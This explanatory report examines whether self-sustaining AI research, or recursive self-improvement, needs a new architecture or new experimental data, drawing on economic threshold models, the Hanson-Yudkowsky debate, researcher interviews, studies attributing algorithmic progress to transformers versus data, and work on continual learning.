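# Does self-sustaining AI research need a new architecture or new experimental data?

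## What would make AI research self-sustaining, and why might something be missing?

Recursive self-improvement is any process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems. It has already begun. Companies that build AI models use them to write code and run tests, then use the improved models for the same work. Nobody knows whether this loop could keep speeding up without more human researchers or a larger supply of computer chips. Some researchers argue that it would first need either a new kind of model or a system that runs experiments and learns from the results without people. Others think that present methods are enough, or that the outcome will depend on the supply of computing power, whatever the models are like.

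### One round of AI development

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture is the fixed plan for how its parts connect and what it can store and update. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the model's outputs fit a body of data or score well on a set of tasks. Researchers call the computation this takes "compute".

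A round of development starts with an idea, such as a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters that might let it learn as much in fewer steps. A researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the new rule and another with the old rule, and compares them. This computational experiment uses experimental compute. Next, she evaluates the models on tasks that were not used in training and checks that the gain won't vanish in a larger model. Ideas that pass go into the full training run, which uses training compute. The company then deploys the finished model to customers and its own staff, and every answer the model gives uses inference compute.

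Trial runs use most of the computing power in AI research, although the full training run gets more public attention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the rest went to runs that did not contribute directly to a public product.

AI output can feed back into almost any of these steps. A deployed model can suggest the next idea, write the code for the trial, run it and read the result. It can also grade another model's answers or write text for the next model to train on (synthetic data). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists cases ranging from AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 to AI that ran experiments to improve other AI systems in 2026.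 None of these cases shows that the loop could run without people, or that it would speed up if it did.

### Assistance, automation, acceleration, explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several of these possibilities. In a short note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model to its successors. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for fully autonomous improvement. Cunningham and colleagues drop it as a technical term and define narrower terms instead.

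The weakest case is assistance, in which people do the research, AI speeds up parts of it, and the results help improve the AI. Most technologies have some feedback of this kind. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computers.

Full automation means that AI does every research task that people now do. Cunningham and colleagues define a related idea, automatability, as the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements that at least match those of human researchers at equal cost. A company might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or because new practices spread slowly.

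Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This does not require full automation, since a laboratory with a thousand human researchers could meet the definition as long as it did not need to hire more. Full automation is also not sufficient, though people often assume it is. A fully automated laboratory could fail to meet the definition if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its AI's ability to make them.

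Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. This is a property of an equation, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally; the usual view is that the equation describes a period of very fast growth and stops matching reality before capabilities become infinite. In ordinary use, the phrase means that each AI system develops a better one, and does so faster than the system before it did.

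### The threshold

Cunningham and colleagues build their account on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. One simple measure is the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

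Progress in efficiency supplies better tools and ideas for further research, but it also uses up the easy discoveries. The net effect can be expressed as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the rate of new discovery when efficiency rises by one per cent and all outside inputs stay fixed. If the rate of discovery rises by only half a per cent, the new gains are slightly larger than before, but efficiency has grown by a larger percentage, so its percentage growth rate falls. That growth rate increases only if the rate of discovery rises by more than one per cent.

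Small differences compound quickly. Take an imaginary laboratory whose efficiency doubles in the first twelve months, and hold the elasticity constant:

| Rise in the rate of discovery for each 1% gain in efficiency | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5% | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

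In the top row, growth slows but never stops. In the middle row, it is exponential. In the bottom row, it accelerates into an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, with doubling times shrinking so fast that any number of doublings would fit into about 41 months.

The rows come from the standard equation dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is efficiency and r is the elasticity. Ord points out that this equation does not distinguish acceleration from explosion, because any constant r above one sends A to infinity by a fixed date. If instead dA/dt = A·log A, growth outruns every exponential, yet A stays finite at every date. The elasticity in that case is always above one but falls towards it. Ord also doubts an explosion because each trip round the loop takes time. If building each successor takes six months, no amount of improvement per step reaches infinity by a fixed date; the time per step would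 have to shrink towards zero.

So far nothing in the equation is special to AI. The same model describes research on crops or on semiconductors, and there, as Cunningham and colleagues report from earlier work, the elasticity is well below one, which is why steady progress in those industries has needed ever more researchers. AI adds another path. Higher efficiency gives more capable models, and more capable models find further improvements. To get the strength of this path, multiply the elasticities along it, then add the product to the direct effect of efficiency on discovery:

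(direct effect) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4, that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a one per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 per cent. The product of the last two figures is 0.4, so the total is 0.8 and growth fades. If the effect of capability on discovery rises from 0.8 to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates, even though the laboratory has no more people or chips. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the real total below the threshold for now.

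The total can also fall after it has crossed the threshold. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and to help less where checking takes many, as in designing architectures.

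### The argument that something is missing

The case for a missing ingredient is an attempt to say in advance why the total must fall. As a chain of premises it goes:

1. A loop that only reworks what it already has runs down.
2. New capability must therefore come from a better learner, which gets more out of the same experience, or from new information.
3. Present systems supply neither without people.
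4. So AI research will not sustain itself until there is either a new architecture or a system that runs experiments and learns from the results.

Some self-improvement loops clearly stall. An optimising compiler translates code written by people into machine instructions and tries to make those instructions fast. When it compiles its own code, the new copy runs faster but produces the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing. A comment addressed to Robin Hanson under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses self-optimising compilers as its example of a loop that stalls because its output is flat or bounded.

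It is much less clear that AI research resembles the compiler. A laboratory that trains a thousand small models learns things nobody knew before, even though all the work happens on its own computers. Whether a model can learn from data it generated is a separate and partly mathematical question. "What it already has" can mean either the text a model trained on or everything that computation could reveal, and the premise is far easier to believe on the narrow reading.

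The conclusion also leaves out options that the premises allow. A better learner could come from applying a better training method to the old architecture. People could keep supplying new information at a constant rate, without an autonomous laboratory, and the acceleration could still meet the definition of self-sustaining. More compute would also increase capability, but the definition excludes growth in compute from outside. To show that the two options are exhaustive, someone would have to show that familiar improvements (better training rules, better use of existing data, faster code) cannot keep the total above one, which is a quantitative claim that logic alone won't settle.

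The two options also overlap. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience while a system is in use, without separate retraining by its developers. It probably belongs to both options, because a model needs some means of updating itself, which is partly a matter of architecture, and what it then learns is new information. According to earlier work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most algorithmic progress also lets a model get more out of the same data. If so, a better learner can partly make up for a shortage of data, and one can't count the two remedies separately.

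Present systems may already do what the second option requires. An AI agent can change a training script, run it, read the score and try again. Whether that counts as learning from the results depends on who chose the score and on whether the results end up in the agent's working notes, which last only until the task ends, or in the parameters of the next model.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The dispute predates today's AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably". A machine better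 than every human designer could still face problems that grow harder faster than its successors improve.

Good's paper has about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and about twenty on cell assemblies, a theory of how groups of neurons store memories. Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He took it for granted that the loop would follow once the machine existed, and he thought the missing piece was something close to what people now call architecture.

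Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Hanson, an economist, argued over the loop in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very sudden rise in one system's abilities. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position, an AI could improve much faster than the society around it because, unlike humans, it could change its basic mental architecture. On this view, existing architectures were so poor that an AI starting from them would take an eternity to improve that much, and better ones would come from deep mathematical insight. Hanson accepted that architecture affects growth rates but doubted that people would soon find one that made so large a difference.

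According to a later summary of Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008, *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "foom" when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to progress at a human pace. The threshold gives a reason for this, since steady exponential growth needs a total of exactly one. But it does not show which side of the threshold a given AI will fall on. A reply to Yudkowsky in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* made that complaint, calling it an open question which sorts of AI would accelerate.

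Hanson's alternative drew on the history of tools. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext. It had a long head start and a plan for self-improvement, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He did not think a few more key insights would have saved the team.

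Hanson applied the same thought to AI in a post called "I Heart Cyc". In the 1980s Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. So he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to ask questions, read, and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and noted that if Lenat was right, a sudden take-off driven by architecture was less plausible.

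Yudkowsky replied that most of Cyc's knowledge was not knowledge at all. He proposed replacing every English word in the system with a random symbol to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, he argued, but Cyc would have almost nothing left, because its words had meaning only for the people who read them. He also pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that swapping all the words a person hears and speaks for random ones would wreck that person's conversation too, and that computers already did many things no one could train a chimpanzee to do.

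Neither man described the systems that came later. Today's language models know a great deal, as Lenat thought an AI would have to, but they learned it from text in training rather than from people entering it fact by fact. That required a learner able to use the text, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint about Cyc but doesn't show that such a learner had to come from deep mathematical insight. The exchange is most useful now as a warning that "knowledge" and "architecture" are hard to separate, because what counts as usable knowledge depends on the system that uses it.

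### What researchers said in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sixteen of the transcripts mention something that could limit progress towards autonomous AI research. Compute came up in eleven interviews and data in five. Some of those who raised compute saw it as an engineering problem that scaling would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One scientist at a leading company saw no limit except perhaps data, which they said "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you."

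They disagreed about whether fundamental ideas are missing. Nearly all accepted that AI might eventually improve itself, but sceptics argued that it would need fundamental breakthroughs to escape local optima, which are designs that no small change can improve even though a very different design would be better. A professor described AI research as an enormous search through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating it. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so.

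Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought the difficulty was instead in sorting good ideas from bad, since AI can generate any number of them. They thought the missing piece was a verifier, meaning anything that checks an output independently of the model that produced it, such as a proof checker or a measurement. Experiments are verifiers for research ideas, so this view fits the case for autonomous experiments better than the case for a new architecture.

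Researchers at the leading companies mostly expected incremental improvements to be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. This split is hard to interpret. The company researchers had seen progress up close, and some said that earlier objections had proved false. But optimists tend to join these companies, which need to impress investors, while several academics described a culture that rewards doubt. The 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample, and one author devised the categories alone. The number of interviews in which a topic came up doesn't measure how many people think it is decisive.

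### Four positions

People who think self-sustaining AI research needs a new architecture believe that current models lack some ability that research depends on, and that more data or practice will not supply it. They expect gains in capability to add less and less to the rate of discovery. To make their case, they have to name the ability and show that neither a better training method nor software around the model could provide it.

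The argument for autonomous experiments and data is that what's missing is information. On this view, models can learn well enough, but they will exhaust what people have written down, and further progress will then depend on running new experiments and checking the results. Some experiments are more demanding than others. Training a small model with a changed method needs only computers, whereas a chemical synthesis needs materials, equipment and time.

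Others say that neither a new architecture nor new experimental data is strictly necessary. Ordinary improvements to existing architectures might push the total above one and keep it there for a long time. The two economists writing for METR list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and of experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The acceleration might also be uneven, because the loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. These could improve quickly while abilities that depend on scarce data about the wider world lag behind.

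The remaining position is that compute is the limit. If ideas are of little use until they are tested, and tests need chips, then more ideas from AI researchers would mostly add to the backlog of untested ones. Economists ask whether research ability and experiments are substitutes or complements, that is, whether better researchers can get by with fewer experiments or each good idea still needs its own. A company can get around the limit by selling access to its better models and buying more chips with the money, a route the strict definition leaves out. Compute then grows as part of the loop, at a rate that depends on customer spending and chip production.

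## How much of past AI progress came from new architectures, and how much from data?

Past progress should give some hint of whether AI research needs a new architecture or new data. Several groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed to the gains of roughly the last decade. Some credit most of the gains to the transformer, the architecture that almost all of today's language models use. Others credit better training data. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

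### Reading a gain off two curves

Researchers usually measure a new method's improvement by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They count compute in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. If an old method needs 10^20 operations to reach that level and a new one needs 10^19, the gain is ten.

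To find the gain, a researcher trains models of several sizes with each method and plots their performance against the compute they used. For language models, performance often means the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss falls along a curve of roughly this form:

loss = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. A and a depend on the method.

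Suppose a new method lowers A but leaves the exponent a alone. If the researcher subtracts E and uses a chart on which each step along either axis multiplies by ten, the new curve runs parallel to the old one. The gain is then the same at every scale. If the new method instead raises the exponent from a to b, its curve is steeper, and the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). Such a change is a scale-dependent improvement. The table compares two imaginary changes, one with a constant gain and one whose gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute:

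| Training compute (operations) | Gain with parallel curves | Gain with a steeper new curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3× | 0.5× |
| 10^18 | 3× | 2× |
| 10^20 | 3× | 8× |
| 10^22 | 3× | 32× |

A researcher who tested both changes at 10^16 operations would keep the first and discard the second, even though the second is worth about ten times as much at 10^22 operations.

### How fast efficiency has risen

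*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes parallel curves and was fitted to data on more than 200 language models.

Anson Ho, the first author, revisited the question in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He now prefers the term "software progress", because the measure combines better algorithms with better data. The studies he collected have central estimates between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Each estimate rests on few data points, because developers often keep their training compute secret and models max out most tests within a few years. Estimates based on so little data can be badly wrong. For example,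 GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute, which, taken at face value, implies a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

Ho also accepts a criticism of his earlier work, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is still about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

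If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. But both are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms can explain such a large gain. He considers two possible explanations, that a few algorithmic changes became more valuable as compute grew, or that much of the gain came from data.

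### The case for one architecture

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the first explanation by training small models, starting with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapping individual parts for older versions. Most of the parts mattered little. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text raised efficiency by 44 per cent, a newer activation function (the rule that shapes each unit's output) raised it by 17 per cent, and different schedules for the size of the training steps changed it by less than 5 per cent. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, raised it by 87 per cent.

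These gains did not multiply. When the group undid four improvements at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.3, while multiplying the individual results would have given 3.4. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

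They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading architecture for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer lets each piece draw directly on all the earlier ones, and it can process all the pieces at once in training. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. But the older and newer transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

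The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a training budget between model size and training text, rather than in architecture. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any budget increase into bigger models. In 2022 another team found that model and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team studied, but that the newer rule gives a nearly tenfold gain at the largest scales.

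Extrapolating these results to 2 × 10^23 operations, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. The move to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the rebalancing for a factor of nearly 10. Because the factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the natural way to compare their shares, and on that scale these two make up 91 per cent of the total. The rest includes a factor of two, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each piece of text.

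The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations for transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the extrapolation to 10^23 reaches at least a millionfold beyond the largest LSTM trained for the study. Over that distance, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. Between the two measured points, the gain rises about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If it kept that pace from 10^15 to 10^23, it would reach about 13,000. At 2.3-fold it would reach about 5,000, and at 2.9-fold about 32,000.

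A later revision of the paper reports measured gains of 7.9 and 29 times. It also cuts the estimated total gain for the period to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360 times, with the two scale-dependent changes still making up 88 per cent. In its sensitivity checks, the estimate ranges from 485 to 35,860 under one way of anchoring the curves, and from 17 to 2.16 million under another. The finding that the transformer's advantage grew across the tested range is much more reliable than any figure for today's largest models.

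If the growth did continue, then some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from one old idea whose benefit grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each uses more compute than the one before. Their efficiency rises 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

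Self-sustaining acceleration by definition has to happen without growth in training compute, so the relevant efficiency gains are those at a fixed compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) recalculates the original figures for a fixed budget of 10^18 operations. The efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

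### Tests on somewhat larger models

A few months earlier, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had reached a similar view using a different method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) used the results that the transformer's inventors published in 2017 to estimate how much compute the architecture saved. On translation between English and other European languages, a small transformer did at least as well as the best single rival model with less than a twentieth of the compute (3.3 × 10^18 operations, compared with 7.7 × 10^19). A larger transformer matched a combination of several rival models with about a fiftieth of their compute.

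The group also trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with three changes that they expected to help at any scale: a form of normalisation, a newer method of marking word positions, and FlashAttention, which speeds up a transformer by moving less data around the chip. *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that together these changes gave a gain of about 3.5 times on a model of about 165 million parameters, compared with 10 to 50 times for the transformer at scale. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent changes account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain from algorithms.

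The paper's own results weaken this contrast a little. Sanderson and colleagues found a combined gain of 3.5 times in a model of about 50 million parameters, but only 1.8 times in one of about 110 million. If that decline is real, even the changes they call independent of scale may help less as models grow. Two variants of the transformer's attention mechanism did better at the larger size. In the smaller model, they needed about one and a half times and twice the baseline's compute to reach the same loss, while in the larger model they needed almost the same compute as the baseline. Neither beat the baseline at either size, so the test supports the idea that small trials can mislead but doesn't show a large gain appearing with scale.

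Josephson concludes that a fast take-off depends on how easily AI can find scale-dependent improvements. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest ones. Josephson replies that the runs a leading laboratory now calls small would have counted as very large a few years ago.

### The case for data

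All of these experiments held the training data fixed, so none of them could measure how much data contributed. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever progress compute doesn't explain, and he argues that much of it comes from data.

His main example is a pair of open-weight models. Qwen3, released in 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, released in 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's training text, which was larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He adds that Llama 2 probably contains more knowledge of things no one tests, such as obscure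 forum posts from 2008.

Companies also spend heavily on data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell labelled data, each have revenue of around a billion dollars, most of it from large AI developers. Doctors and scientists write questions and worked answers for these firms. Developers also pay for training environments, which are simulated websites, terminals and file systems where a model practises a task and receives a score.

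Ho adds distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation can make a small model look very efficient, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Distillation also doesn't by itself produce models better than the best existing one, so it explains efficient small models better than it explains advances at the frontier.

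Millidge admitted that without detailed evidence his case was "theoretically just vibes", and he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same test in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses measured on different texts are not comparable. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

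Together, the newest recipe and the newest data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined improvements. Patel and Han still judge the two kinds of gain to be mostly independent, because simply adding their effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores.

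A large gain from the transformer before 2019 and a large gain from data afterwards could both be real, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for the transformer. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the biggest architectural change. Gundlach and colleagues included that change but measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which barely captures gains from data chosen to teach mathematics or exam skills.

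Patel and Han's models were also small, and careful filtering probably helps small models most because they have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until training on all the data works better. Patel and Han suggest that new model designs helped mainly by keeping very large training runs stable and within memory limits, which made those runs possible. A test at 10^19 operations would miss most of that benefit.

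In *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have contributed less than a tenfold improvement since 2018. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, whereas training the original cost about $43,000. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into factors of roughly 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. He says he has no experience training language models and offers the split only as a plausibility check.

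### Why the numbers do not add up

Ho concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms were both important, but that neither fully explains the speed of progress. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast gains, which suggests that data isn't the full explanation. Scale-dependent algorithms account for progress of about 2.2 times a year, far below his best guess of ten. They also don't easily explain why capabilities improved in the year before his review, when training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more natural explanation.

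Another gap is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Some of the largest recent advances came from this stage, but developers publish too little about how much compute it uses for anyone to estimate a trend. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is also scale-dependent, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but no one has measured the effect cleanly.

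### Rare inventions or steady work on data

If AI progress depends mainly on rare inventions, AI that makes many small improvements may not speed it up much. Self-sustaining AI research would have to produce something like another transformer, and the full value of such a change might appear only in training runs too expensive to repeat often. Much of the past progress would also have come from outside growth in training compute, which self-sustaining acceleration can't rely on.

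Under this account, automated research could still find some improvements through small experiments. The transformer was about six times better than the LSTM even in tiny experiments, so a small trial would have understated its advantage but still revealed it. The Chinchilla rule was harder to find because it made little difference at small scales. Forethought adds that scale dependence can raise or lower forecasts. Past gains at fixed compute were smaller than people thought, but today's much larger compute budgets may have opened up improvements that earlier researchers could not have seen.

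Steady data work looks easier to automate, since an AI system can test each new filter by training a small model on the text that passes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, made this point about many past improvements. Ho says AI might be able to speed up its own progress just by building better training environments, though he doesn't know how much this could achieve.

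But the data gains that Patel and Han measured came mostly from choosing better parts of the same archive of web pages. Selecting from a finite archive can only help so much, so a research loop that relied on it could produce a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe and then slow down. This selection also added no new experimental data. The gains from it show that existing information was badly used rather than that it had run out.

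If each new skill requires more doctors and programmers to write examples, then AI progress still depends on a growing outside input of human labour, and the acceleration isn't self-sustaining. Millidge takes the need for so much hand-made material as a sign that current models lack a core ability to learn, and he doubts that covering human skills one by one would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

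Ho lowered his estimate of the chance of an explosion driven by software. A higher rate of software progress makes one look more likely, but scale dependence makes it look less likely, and he judged the second effect to be stronger. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in one year.

### Why history cannot show that another architecture is necessary

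Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, since the small refinements they tested added so little. That is a reasonable guess from their results, but their study covers only one large architectural transition, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such transitions happen or what happens without them. The second-largest gain in their study, the Chinchilla rule, came from training the existing architecture differently.

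Even the one case shows only that the transformer did better than the design it replaced. The comparison used a standard LSTM and left out variants developed after 2018, and the group acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. Most researchers put their effort into transformers after 2017, so we don't know how far LSTMs or some third design would have come with the same effort. A large measured gain therefore doesn't establish that progress would have stopped without the transformer.

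The data results have a similar weakness, because Qwen3 shows that a nearly unchanged architecture had a lot of room for improvement in 2023, but not how much it has now. The threshold for acceleration also depends on how much a gain in capability speeds up further discovery when outside inputs stay fixed. Dividing past progress between architecture and data doesn't reveal this, because researchers, chips and spending all grew together over the years these studies cover. Showing that a new architecture is necessary would require evidence that transformers lack some ability research depends on, and that more training, better data or added software cannot provide it.

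## Do today's models lack an ability that only a new architecture could supply?

Critics of the transformer say that it cannot keep learning after release, remember things for long, learn from few examples, predict the physical world or handle unfamiliar problems. A missing ability makes a new architecture necessary only if AI research depends on that ability and nothing else can supply it. Most of the evidence concerns only whether today's models have these abilities.

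### Fixed weights and temporary context

A transformer's context window holds the text the model is processing, up to a fixed length. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, or weights, so the model loses anything a user teaches it once that text leaves the window.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones. A model can still learn a good deal within its context window. It can pick up an invented notation from a few examples and use it correctly, which researchers call in-context learning.

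### Continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that fixed weights seriously limit models. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

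Patel's example is a new employee, who learns from mistakes and may take months to become useful. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a summary in which he says big companies make little use of language models because the models lack basic abilities, not because managers are slow to change. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI companies' models were close to learning on the job as people do, the companies would have no reason to buy training environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel.

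An AI system without continual learning might forget which research ideas failed last month or how the laboratory's code behaves. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes training models on their experience in deployment, which it says developers usually discard.

Even if a model can't learn continually, a laboratory can record every experiment and train the next model on the records. Updates every few months aren't continual learning in the strict sense, but they still feed the results back into later research. The delay would limit how fast this loop runs, though it wouldn't necessarily stop it.

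Updating the weights constantly is harder, because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Adjusting them for a new task can destroy an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger language models forgot more. A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new after long training on changing data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-authored a 2024 paper on this problem, known as loss of plasticity. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes one defence, which is to freeze the original weights and add new parameters for each task.

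*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a transformer with 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to learn to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions improved its finance performance by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method, which changes the weights but keeps the model close to its own earlier answers, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

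That cautious method did badly when facts changed. After updates from monthly copies of Wikipedia, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did better with the changed facts. But it failed at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise.

No method worked well everywhere, so Douglas's prediction hadn't come true for models of this kind by July 2026. The study used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and larger models might behave differently. The study also found useful weight updates that didn't change the transformer's architecture, so it doesn't show that continual learning needs a new one.

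### Durable memory

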